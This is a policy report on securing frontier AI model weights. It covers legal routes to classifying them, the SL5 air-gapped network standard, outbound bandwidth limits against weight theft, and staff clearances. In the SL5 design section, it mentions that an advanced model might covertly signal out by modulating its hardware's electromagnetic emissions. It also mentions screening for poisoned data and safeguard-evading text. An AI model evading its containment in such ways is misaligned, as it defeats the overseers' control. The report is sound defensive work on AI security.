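### SILEX

The closest precedent for classifying a commercial product is SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems began developing it in 1992, and in 1996 the American company USEC bought the rights to develop it further. In June 2001, a notice in the Federal Register (2001) announced that the energy secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. Cheaper enrichment could help a country make bomb material as well as reactor fuel.

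The owners of SILEX did not object. An Energy Department official called the process "non-adversarial", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). The case therefore doesn't show what would happen if an owner refused.

Secrecy did not end the commercial project either. In 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed GE-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, as FAS reported. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to classify models and keep the companies in business. But an enrichment plant sells uranium, and buyers can't learn from the uranium how the lasers work. An AI company sells the use of the model itself, so it is much less clear that a model on sale could stay secret.

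SILEX was not quite the only case of its kind. FAS at first said it was, then published a correction after current and former classification officials recalled a similar laser method and some fusion technology that a private company, KMS Fusion, developed in the early 1970s. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission also told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification.

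The 1972 notice could be a more useful precedent for AI than SILEX. Under a similar approach, developers would report a dangerous ability once they had demonstrated it, and officials would then decide what had to be secret. But thieves could take the weights before anyone demonstrated the ability. In all these cases, officials relied on a statute that already covered the subject.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

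The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work. If an agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent and Trademark Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. FAS points out that this applies even to inventions the government neither owns nor controls.

Invention secrecy orders are fairly common. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government issued 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020. Private inventors received only 76 orders in the five years to 2024, and none in the final year.

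An AI company can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent. It has no reason to include model weights in an application, and patenting a training method would require it to disclose the method publicly. The Act could therefore stop a developer from publishing an algorithmic insight it had tried to patent, but it could not force the developer to protect the insights it keeps secret, which are usually the ones spies would most like to steal.

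### Restricted but unclassified information

Some information is legally restricted without being classified. Safeguards Information, for example, covers details of how nuclear plants are protected, such as their guard forces, alarms and security plans. Congress created the category in 1980 by amending the Atomic Energy Act, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes the rules. People who want access generally need a background check and a need-to-know, but not a clearance. The rules cover private companies' information, and anyone who discloses it without permission can face civil or criminal penalties.

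An exact equivalent for AI would protect a developer's security plans rather than its weights. This would still be useful, because an attacker could use the plans to learn where copies of the weights are kept and who can access them. A category for the weights would go further, because it would restrict the company's main product.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a much broader label, for unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. ISOO (2026) issued new guidance on CUI in September, so the CUI programme is also in force. The label covers information that the government holds or that a company holds on its behalf. It does not cover weights that a company trained for itself and keeps on its own systems, for much the same reason that the classification order does not cover them.

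CUI also offers only weak secrecy. In 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for power to exempt such information from public-access laws (CBS News, *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, 2026), which suggests that the label alone does not keep records from the public.

### What a new statute would have to settle

Creating a restricted category for privately held model weights would almost certainly require a new statute. The rules on Restricted Data, Safeguards Information and patent secrecy each depend on an act of Congress that specifies what information it covers, and none of those acts covers AI. Export controls come closest because they can apply to private technology, but they only restrict who may receive it and don't make it a government secret.

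Congress could write a born-secret law for AI, but defining which models it covers would be difficult. A physicist working on uranium enrichment knows that the subject is sensitive, whereas an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. If the law made models secret based on their abilities, a company could create a state secret without knowing it, and an engineer could commit a crime by showing a colleague the model file.

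Under the nuclear rules, new information that appears to meet the definition of Restricted Data is presumed secret until an official decides whether it does. A similar rule for AI would be a partial solution. The law could protect the weights produced by every training run above a set amount of computing power, then give officials a fixed period, say 30 days after training, to decide whether the protection should continue. Officials would probably lift it quickly for most models.

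A category modelled on Safeguards Information would be less drastic. Congress could limit who may hold weights and how they store them, while still letting the company sell access. This would resemble a minimum security requirement, but it could bind everyone who has a copy, including cloud companies, outside testers and former engineers. For most of the dangers from theft, this seems a better fit than full classification because it doesn't give officials control of the product.

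### Free speech objections

Any of these laws could face a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher concluded that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. This seems plausible. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read a model's billions of weights for that purpose.

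If Mark and Scher are right, the government would find it easier to restrict weights than algorithmic insights. They called the classification of AI research a classic prior restraint, since it would stop scientists from publishing their own ideas. But they thought limits on releasing a model openly, or offering access to it online, would also be a kind of prior restraint. Even a law that covered only weights could therefore be challenged in court.

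Supporters of secrecy can reply that most leading American developers already refuse to publish their weights, so ordering them to keep the weights secret suppresses no speech. This is a good answer for those companies, but it doesn't work for a company that wants to release its model openly or a university researcher who wants to publish a paper.

Supporters of classification can also cite the *Progressive* ruling, which allowed a prior restraint to prevent a catastrophe. Judge Warren rejected the argument that other countries would get the hydrogen bomb eventually, because delaying the spread of weapons of mass destruction can matter a great deal. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. Amodei estimates that the American lead in AI is a year at most, so secrecy would delay a rival for far less time. A judge might accept a short period of secrecy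 for a model that could help to design a pandemic virus, but reject ten years of secrecy for a model that was merely the best at hacking, and only briefly.

The long use of patent secrecy orders gives less support for classifying privately trained models than it appears to, because courts have never ruled on whether the orders violate the First Amendment. FAS (2013) thought that orders on private inventors might be particularly open to a First Amendment challenge, but knew of none that had been brought. Unlike a lone inventor, a frontier developer could afford to bring one.

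In its 1979 brief in the *Progressive* case, the scientists' federation warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, where some details should stay secret but the public urgently needed to discuss the policy. It urged the two sides to settle out of court. The first case over a model may be settled that way, since there are only a handful of frontier developers and all of them want to stay on good terms with the government.

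### Property objections

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule. Weights that a company spent billions of dollars training and has carefully kept secret would probably qualify.

Whether classifying a model takes the company's property depends on what the company can still do with the model. Courts often allow rules that make property less valuable without requiring the government to pay the owner, so a law that made developers use secure buildings or limit access to the weights would probably survive. An order that banned all commercial use would be much more vulnerable, because the company would still have the weights but could neither sell nor use them.

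The government could answer this objection by paying compensation, which inventors can already claim under the Invention Secrecy Act for the damage a secrecy order causes. But compensation for a frontier model could be enormous. If an order reduced the value of a $1.3 trillion company by 5%, its shareholders would lose $65 billion. Congress would probably have to approve such an amount, so the cost alone might stop officials from classifying a successful commercial model. Payment also would not address the free speech objection.

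### The legal routes compared

The answers in this table are for weights that a company trained without government money or classified data.

| Route | What it covers | Who decides | Does it reach the weights? | Must Congress act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Officials with authority to classify | No | Almost certainly |
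| Contract or purchase, followed by classification | Weights made for the government or sold to it | The agency, if the company agrees | Yes, for those copies | Only to provide the money |
| Government takeover of a developer | Everything the developer owns | The president and Congress | Yes | Yes, for a seizure or a large purchase |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy | The secretary or deputy secretary of energy, for private work | Possibly, if the weights contain nuclear secrets | Yes, for any other subject |
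| Patent secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | The Patent and Trademark Office, on an agency's advice | No, though it can reach training methods | Yes |
| Safeguards Information | Security details of nuclear plants and materials | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No | Yes |
| Controlled unclassified information | Sensitive information held by or for the government | Agencies, under existing laws and policies | No | Yes |
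| A new category for model weights | Whatever Congress specifies | Whoever Congress names | Yes, if it survives in court | Yes |

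## What training on an isolated network requires and costs

A law or secrecy order that required protection against the most capable states would probably force developers to train their models on isolated networks. The most detailed public plan for such a network is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which the SL5 Task Force published in March. About 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier developers, worked on the technical side. The standard is still a preliminary draft and remained at version 0.1 after a June update (SL5 Task Force, 2026).

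Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so nothing on the network serves the public. The company decides for itself which models are capable enough to need this protection. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and relies on existing government standards for the rest.

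### The design, from the outside in

The developer sets up an air-gapped network, where its researchers develop, train and use models. The network can link several sites, such as a remote data centre and an office in San Francisco. Data sent between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

Every computer on the network, including those on researchers' desks, has to be in a space built much like a SCIF. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding blocks radio signals, because a spy outside can sometimes learn what a computer is doing from the signals it gives off.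 Special power equipment prevents the same kind of spying through the power lines.

The weights stay in a weight enclave, a smaller isolated part of the network. Only systems that need direct access to the weights operate there, mainly those that train the model, run it or study its inner workings. These systems sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding is partly a precaution against the model itself, since Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might be able to send out messages by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave per second.

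Inside an enclave, computers run only approved programs. The company tests each program and adds a cryptographic signature, and the AI chips check the signature before running the program. Elsewhere on the network, researchers and AI models can run unreviewed code on confined machines with few privileges. The company's AI systems that do research would run most of their experiments there.

In an ordinary data centre, conventional computers called hosts control the AI chips and can usually read their memory. The draft requires chips that protect the weights even from a host that an attacker has taken over. Data reaches the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally and encrypts the results before the host can read them. The chips must also encrypt their links with each other, prove their identity with keys from the factory, reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and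 resist physical tampering.

Everything from outside first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal network. Automated tools look for poisoned training data and for text designed to get past a model's safeguards, and people review what the tools flag. The company has to screen images, audio, code and configuration files as well as text. In the draft, this screening is the defense against attacks like the one on DeepSeek's R1.

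### How long the weights take to leave

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) pointed out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over its network, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes that way, whatever software they broke into. Under an outbound bandwidth limit, the time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the number of bits that can leave per second.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits. The file is 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. It would take about 27 minutes to leave at 10 gigabits per second, a normal speed for a data centre, and about five years at 100 kilobits per second. (A kilobit is an eighth of a kilobyte.)

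The same limit restricts the model's useful output. Models write in tokens, fragments of text that average somewhat less than a word, and the last column of the table assumes 32 bits per token.

| Outbound limit per second | Time to copy the 2-terabyte file | Time if the thief first compresses it to 1 bit per weight | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits | 27 minutes | 100 seconds | 312 million |
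| 1 megabit | 185 days | 12 days | 31,000 |
| 100 kilobits | 5 years | 116 days | 3,100 |

At 100 kilobits per second, a company with 1,000 researchers could give each of them 270,000 tokens a day, more than anyone can read. But the draft is for companies that use AI systems to do their research, and AI systems produce far more text than people do. About 60 AI agents writing continuously at 50 tokens a second each would use up the limit.

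Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. The enclave can house systems that exchange a lot of data with the model. The company can remove the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or have the model send out only a plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside work out the details. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further by having a weaker model write all the text and send questions to the strongest model, whose answers contain only a few bits. If ten bits were enough for each request, 100 kilobits per second would carry 10,000 requests a second.

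A public service is much harder to protect. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 terabytes, as much data as the whole file every 12 hours. Any output limit high enough to serve customers would also let a thief smuggle out the weights by disguising them as answers, and rivals could still learn from the real answers.

Upload limits offer less protection if the thief compresses the weights before sending them out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that compression to about one bit per weight is probably feasible if the thief can retrain the damaged model afterwards. That would shorten a five-year theft to about four months. Even so, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

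Defenders can also compress the model's output, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text is generally easier to compress than weights. This helps a company that only uses the model internally, because it can lower the limit without losing output. It wouldn't be enough for the public service, because if the service compressed each token to 8 bits and the thief compressed each weight to 1 bit, a day's output would be eight times as large as the stolen file.

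Thiergart and colleagues don't set a number for the limit. A sensible limit would depend on the size of the model, how far a thief could compress it and how long it needs protection. A model that will be obsolete in a year doesn't need a limit that delays theft by five years. The limit also works only if the model is much larger than the output its users need, so a very capable but small model would need other protection.

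### What isolation disrupts

Developers sometimes spread a training run across several data centres because no single site has enough power or chips. The chips at all the sites usually have to combine their results after every step, often within seconds. Under the draft, each site would have its own enclave. A 2-terabyte update would take five years to leave an enclave at 100 kilobits per second, so staff would have to carry it out on an encrypted drive.

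Carrying one 2-terabyte drive a day between sites moves as much data as a connection of about 185 megabits per second, more than 1,800 times the limit. But two sites that exchange one drive a day can combine their results only once a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that this might work for reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error and spends much of its time generating attempts. They concede that training across several sites might be infeasible. The alternative is to train at one enormous site.

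The ban on unsigned code would slow individual researchers. A machine-learning engineer normally writes a few lines, runs them, looks at the result and tries again, but the draft prohibits this kind of interactive coding inside an enclave. In a hypothetical example, an engineer who makes an attempt every 20 minutes makes 24 in an eight-hour day. If testing and signing took four hours per attempt, the same engineer would make about two. The loss would be smaller for work that researchers can do on less capable models outside the enclave, and largest for debugging a training run that fails only at full size.

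Outside data and software would also arrive more slowly. If a developer collected 10 billion web documents and its tools flagged one in 10,000, people would have a million documents to review. At a minute each, that would take one person about eight years of work, or 100 people about a month. The draft allows the developer to review a sample instead of every flagged document. Developers that train models to browse the live web would also have to copy websites into the network or build imitations of them.

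In a large enough cluster, some component fails every few hours, so repairs are constant during training. On an isolated network, a chip maker's engineers can't log in remotely to find the fault. If they come in person without the highest level of company vetting, someone who has it must escort them the whole time and log what they do. A developer that rents its computers would also need the cloud company to accept these rules for its own technicians, which might rule out sharing a building with other customers.

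It is less clear how many people would have to work under these conditions. Nevo told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that SL5 would not put a whole company in a SCIF, because most work doesn't need direct access to the full model's weights. But under the SL5 draft, the isolated network also protects research and software that could help a rival build similar models. Everyone who uses that material would need to work in a shielded space, even if they never used the weights. Protecting only the weights would therefore affect far fewer people than protecting this material too.

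Location also matters to engineers. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers the same about North Dakota, and expected engineers to join a start-up instead. A secure office in San Francisco would avoid the problem only if the company can protect the long-distance link to its data centre.

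### Problems the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. They raise this mainly about training across sites, but the same doubt would apply to a link from a city office to the chips. If such links aren't secure enough, the engineers may have to live near the chips.

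The draft also describes detecting malicious data as an unsolved research problem, and says the best tools available can't stop sophisticated attackers. It still requires developers to screen all incoming data with these tools, which would catch cruder attacks. Developers would keep records so that they could check old data again when better tools appeared.

Even if the chip runs only signed code, an attacker who controls the host might run approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that leaks the weights. The chip could refuse any sequence the company hasn't approved, as one research design already does. Alternatively, the company could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and check those. Nobody yet knows whether either method is practical for the varied work of training and studying frontier models.

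The draft lets the company's own security chief or site manager accredit its secure spaces, whereas government officials accredit a SCIF. The draft lists this as an open question, and it should probably worry a regulator more than most of the others, because the Pentagon's contractors did poorly when they certified themselves. It is also unresolved whether private vetting of staff is good enough without the government's help.

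### Money and time

Nevo gave the best-known cost estimate, "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities. His plan starts with a study of whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether existing buildings could be converted. The defence or energy department would then pay for small pilots that can run models but not pretrain them. If those worked, the government and industry would build the full-scale facilities together. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them the way contractors operate the national laboratories.

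Nevo's estimate of "tens of billions" is rough and has no breakdown. An ordinary data centre for frontier training can also cost tens of billions, mostly because of the chips, so the estimate doesn't show how much extra the security would cost, which is what a company or legislator would most want to know.

The SL5 draft contains no construction costs, and prices for existing SCIFs are a poor guide because most are offices or suites of rooms. A hypothetical example suggests that delay could cost more than construction. Suppose a data centre has a million square feet of floor space and $30 billion of computing equipment. If SCIF-style construction added $1,000 per square foot, it would cost an extra $1 billion, about 3% of the price of the equipment. If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years and the security work delays opening by six months, the delay would cost $3 billion in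 depreciation.

Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Chips may be the hardest part of that schedule. Manufacturers have to include the security features before they finish a chip's design, and according to the draft, these features take years to develop. If a new chip took three years from early design to installation, a feature that developers need at the end of 2029 would have to be in designs that begin now.

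Current chips have some of the features. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory, but they depend on the host's processor for this. Commercial chip makers also generally don't claim to protect against physical attacks. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, adds encryption across a whole rack of chips, according to VentureBeat. This should help protect the links between chips, but it won't on its own stop someone who can open the chip.

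The effect on productivity is even less certain. Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown was hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured how much an air gap slows frontier AI research. Older experience with military software may be a poor guide, because programmers now rely heavily on AI tools that run on outside servers. A frontier developer can install its own models on its isolated network, but it would have to negotiate separately for each of the other companies' products it uses, find computers to run them on and keep them up to date.

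### Running a finished model is easier

Companies and agencies already run commercial models on isolated government networks. Training there is harder, mainly because it involves more change, more data and more people.

| | Running a finished model | Training a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Can stay the same for months | Changes as researchers work |
| Incoming data | Users' questions and documents | Enormous datasets, partly from the public web |
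| Outgoing data | Answers, which can be short | Very little, unless training spans several sites |
| Size | A modest cluster can serve one agency | Tens of thousands of chips or more |
| People | A few operators | Researchers, engineers and repair crews |

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It has as few features as possible, so engineers can prove mathematically that the most important parts behave as intended. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. It now thinks facilities like this one can already be built with proven technology, but that claim doesn't cover training.

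The restrictions are severe even for running models. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists the main design decisions in a project to protect an AI data centre from a state: fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. Users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". RAND recommends its facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses.

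The best-known example of an isolated commercial model is at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived there with armed security and the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Keating (2026) reported this in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, in a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Because the weights were carried by hand, OpenAI didn't have to connect its network to the laboratory's.

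According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), the model ran on Venado, a supercomputer that has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips and is shared by three nuclear laboratories. Venado was a powerful machine for running o3 but would be far too small to train a frontier model. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second, a reasonable figure for that generation, Venado would need about three years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that many American laws and proposals use as a threshold.

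Commercial models have also run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was for a while one of the only language models approved for them. Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the secure software and cloud under a 2024 deal (Fortune, 2026). A developer can therefore serve such customers without building its own secure facilities. But isolating the copies on classified networks did not protect the originals on the developer's own servers.

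A few projects go further and adapt models on isolated networks. In June 2026, Palantir and NVIDIA began offering agencies a system for training NVIDIA's open models on the agencies' own data, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*. The Pentagon has also been planning to let companies train copies of commercial models on classified data in accredited data centres. A trial with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, would come first. Until the classified training begins, the models could process classified data but not be trained on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

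In both cases, most of the work is done before the model reaches the isolated network. Adapting a model takes far less computing power and data than training one from scratch. No public record exists of anyone training a frontier model from scratch on an air-gapped network. A government could have done so secretly, but the chips and electricity would be hard to hide.

The government's experience also suggests that AI developers shouldn't rely too heavily on an air gap. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the networks for classified nuclear weapons systems are air-gapped but still not immune to attack. The systems around them, such as data staging areas and shared cloud tools, often have weaker protection. An AI developer's isolated network would have similar systems around it, and attackers would probably start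 there.

### Preparing now and isolating later

Isolation is most burdensome when people have to work under it, but buildings and chips take the longest to prepare. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants developers to prepare the slow parts now and switch to full isolation only when they decide they need it. The draft sets a target of being able to switch within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months and warns that, without a special effort, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems have automated AI research.

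Nevo supports the same strategy, arguing that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress because nobody has to use them until the danger justifies it. His pilot facilities would also provide a secure place to move a model in an emergency, if its importance became clear only after training.

Some preparations are very cheap. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post for chief information security officers, suggests laying extra network cables before anyone needs them. A company could also check, with its employees' consent, which websites they rely on and find replacements, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could let engineers try an early version of a secure tool for accessing weights and return to the old way while the security team fixes the problems they report. If the company waited until an emergency, the engineers would have to use whatever the team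 could build in a hurry.

Los Alamos used this strategy on a small scale with Venado, which ran unclassified science in its first year and then moved to a classified network, as the laboratory had always planned. But Los Alamos already had secure buildings and cleared staff, and a frontier developer's cluster would be much larger. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. If they practise the switch there, they will learn whether six months is realistic.

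An air gap can't undo an earlier theft, which is a serious weakness of the strategy. A state that expects a developer to isolate its network has a good reason to break in beforehand. It could steal algorithmic insights and partly trained weights, recruit employees, or hide malicious code in software that the developer will later bring into the isolated network. Developers would have to check or rebuild much of what they brought in, and six months isn't long for that. To limit the problem, a developer could start its next model on the isolated network and leave its current models outside.

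Someone also has to decide when to switch to the isolated network. Preparation makes the switch quicker, but a company that isolates its network before its rivals do is still the only one to lose productivity. Thiergart suggested giving cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to developers that reach a high security level. These rewards would help pay for construction, but they seem unlikely to persuade a company to slow its researchers while it is competing to stay ahead.

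A law could set the trigger in advance, such as a test result showing that a model can do most of a developer's research. It could also require developers to prove they are ready by moving a small cluster to the isolated network once a year and training a small model there. Regulators don't yet have much official guidance for such a rule. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) makes only basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards, calls frontier training centres a distinct class of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in them.

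Some experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report doubted that any system could stop a state's top-priority operation. Their doubt is a good reason to have government hackers test a pilot before anyone spends tens of billions of dollars. It is a weaker objection to cheap preparations like cables and trial software, which would also be useful at lower security levels.

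## Clearances, foreign staff and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

A foreign intelligence service can still recruit an engineer who works on an isolated network. Governments try to reduce that risk with security clearances, and if officials classified a frontier model, everyone who handled it would need one. Many of the people who build these models can't get a clearance because they aren't American citizens.

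### Who can get a clearance

RAND explains that a government agency must sponsor anyone applying for a US security clearance, and that the applicant's duties must require access to classified information. A developer without classified work therefore has no ordinary way to get its engineers cleared, even if it wants the government to check them for links to foreign spies.

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators then examine their job history, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use. They may also interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. In the last stage, called adjudication, officials weigh the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance. The government then keeps checking records for signs of trouble while the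 person holds it. This continuous vetting covers about 984,000 company employees, ClearanceJobs reported.

Only US citizens are eligible for a security clearance, which rules out permanent residents as well as people on temporary visas. LawAI, which studied how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, concluded that this rule excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in America. In rare cases a non-citizen with scarce skills can get limited access to information up to the Secret level, but that wouldn't help with a model classified as Top Secret.

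LawAI also thought the drug-use standards might disqualify or discourage citizens, especially in places like Silicon Valley where drug use is more common. It recommended that agencies consider only more recent drug use, or grant more waivers to people with critical skills. Agencies could do either without changing the citizenship rule.

### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, gave an industry committee its latest averages for company employees in 2026. ClearanceJobs published them:

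| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

An engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance would wait eight months on average. In that time, at the rate RAND cited, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance. A new employee could easily miss most of the project they were hired for.

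Official figures for the whole government look better. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), cases in the category that includes Top Secret took 148 days in the first three months of 2026, down from 206 a year earlier but still above the target of 75. But these figures leave out the slowest 10% of cases, while the figures for company employees include everyone. If nine people wait 100 days and a tenth waits 1,000, leaving out the tenth lowers the average from 190 days to 100.

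Older trends are hard to trust because GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that much of the data reported to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait for a clearance. The recent improvement may not last either, because the number of unfinished investigations is rising again. It was around 100,000 early in 2026. By the middle of the year it had reached 121,000 according to the Performance Accountability Council's main report, or more than 152,000 according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

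The supplement estimates that about 80% of people start work before the final decision, after a preliminary one based on forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks, although only about half of agencies supplied data. The preliminary decision takes about 24 days for high-risk positions. It doesn't give new employees access to classified information, so they might spend the remaining months on unclassified work. The government can also grant temporary access. In January 2025 President Trump authorised it at the highest levels for some of his staff, for up to six months, while their investigations continued. He could do something similar for AI engineers who are citizens, but a spy might then gain access before the investigation was finished.

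DCSA also hopes that AI will speed up background checks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quoted an official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. This could help a great deal with routine record checks, but it will help less if cases still wait four months for adjudication, which is now the longest stage.

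### How many researchers are foreign nationals

No public figures show how many employees of frontier developers are foreign nationals. The available data cover AI researchers more broadly and record where they were born or educated.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* collected the most recent numbers on AI researchers' backgrounds. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. MacroPolo, a think tank project that tracked AI researchers, found that 38% of those who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

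In 2025 AI Frontiers cited an older MacroPolo figure for the claim that nearly half of top-tier researchers came originally from China. That figure is out of date, and it covers roughly the top fifth of researchers by MacroPolo's ranking, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38%.

None of these numbers is the share of researchers who couldn't get a clearance. Someone who took a degree in Beijing 20 years ago may be an American citizen today, and an American who studied in London counts as foreign-educated. The share of non-citizens must be lower than 70%, perhaps much lower. But even a third would be a serious problem for a developer that had to clear its whole research staff. If the team had 300 people, 100 couldn't qualify without becoming US citizens, and the other 200 would wait months for their clearances.

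Citizens with family abroad may also find the clearance process harder, since investigators look closely at foreign contacts. People who can't work on frontier models in America can do so elsewhere. Just Security points out that China actively recruits AI researchers, including leading foreigners with no ties to the country. Some researchers excluded by a rule meant to keep knowledge from China could therefore take that knowledge there.

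### Foreign investors and facility clearances

A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before it can hold classified material. The government won't grant one while the company has unresolved foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the rules for contractors, a company has a FOCI problem if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it is used, to direct the company's business in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts.

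The company has to report foreign shareholders who own 5% or more of any class of its shares, along with foreign directors, foreign debts and substantial foreign income. The remedy then depends on how much control the foreigners have:

- If a foreign investor has a minority stake and no right to a board seat, the board can often solve the problem with a resolution that shuts the investor out of classified matters.
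- If the investor has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company, the company signs a security control agreement, and directors who are cleared American citizens oversee the classified work.
- If foreigners control the company, they may have to hand their votes to cleared Americans. A looser arrangement, the special security agreement, lets them keep some say, but the company may then need a separate government finding before it can see Top Secret material.

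Several frontier developers have large foreign investors. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders, and Anthropic has raised money from the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. If the developers needed facility clearances, these investments would have to go through the FOCI process, but they probably wouldn't prevent the developers from getting cleared. A 5% stake in Anthropic would have cost about $65 billion in November 2026, and most foreign funds own far less than that. A fund with no board seat or veto also has little control that the rules would need to remove. Google DeepMind has a different difficulty because its owner is American but its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London.

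The company's paperwork may also be quicker than clearing its staff. In 90% of cases, DCSA aims to finish vetting a company's facility clearance and foreign ownership within 14 days of receiving a complete package. It aims to have any remedy in place within 45 days on average. These are targets, and a developer with thousands of investors and customers around the world would be an unusually complicated case.

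Anthropic could serve classified networks through partners such as Palantir. But if the weights themselves were classified, a partner's clearance would no longer be enough, because Anthropic would be holding classified material in its own data centres.

### Vetting without the government

Gekker and colleagues suggest that, for staff in sensitive roles, the government could run only the most important parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance. Non-citizens might be eligible. Companies would also get a check they can't buy, because private investigators have no access to intelligence files.

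The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues shows how far a company could go in vetting staff on its own. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), from ordinary corporate jobs at SenL-1 to custodians of the model weights at SenL-5. Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86", named after the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company would check the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use.

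| Level | Vetting | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | A nondisclosure agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | The same |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
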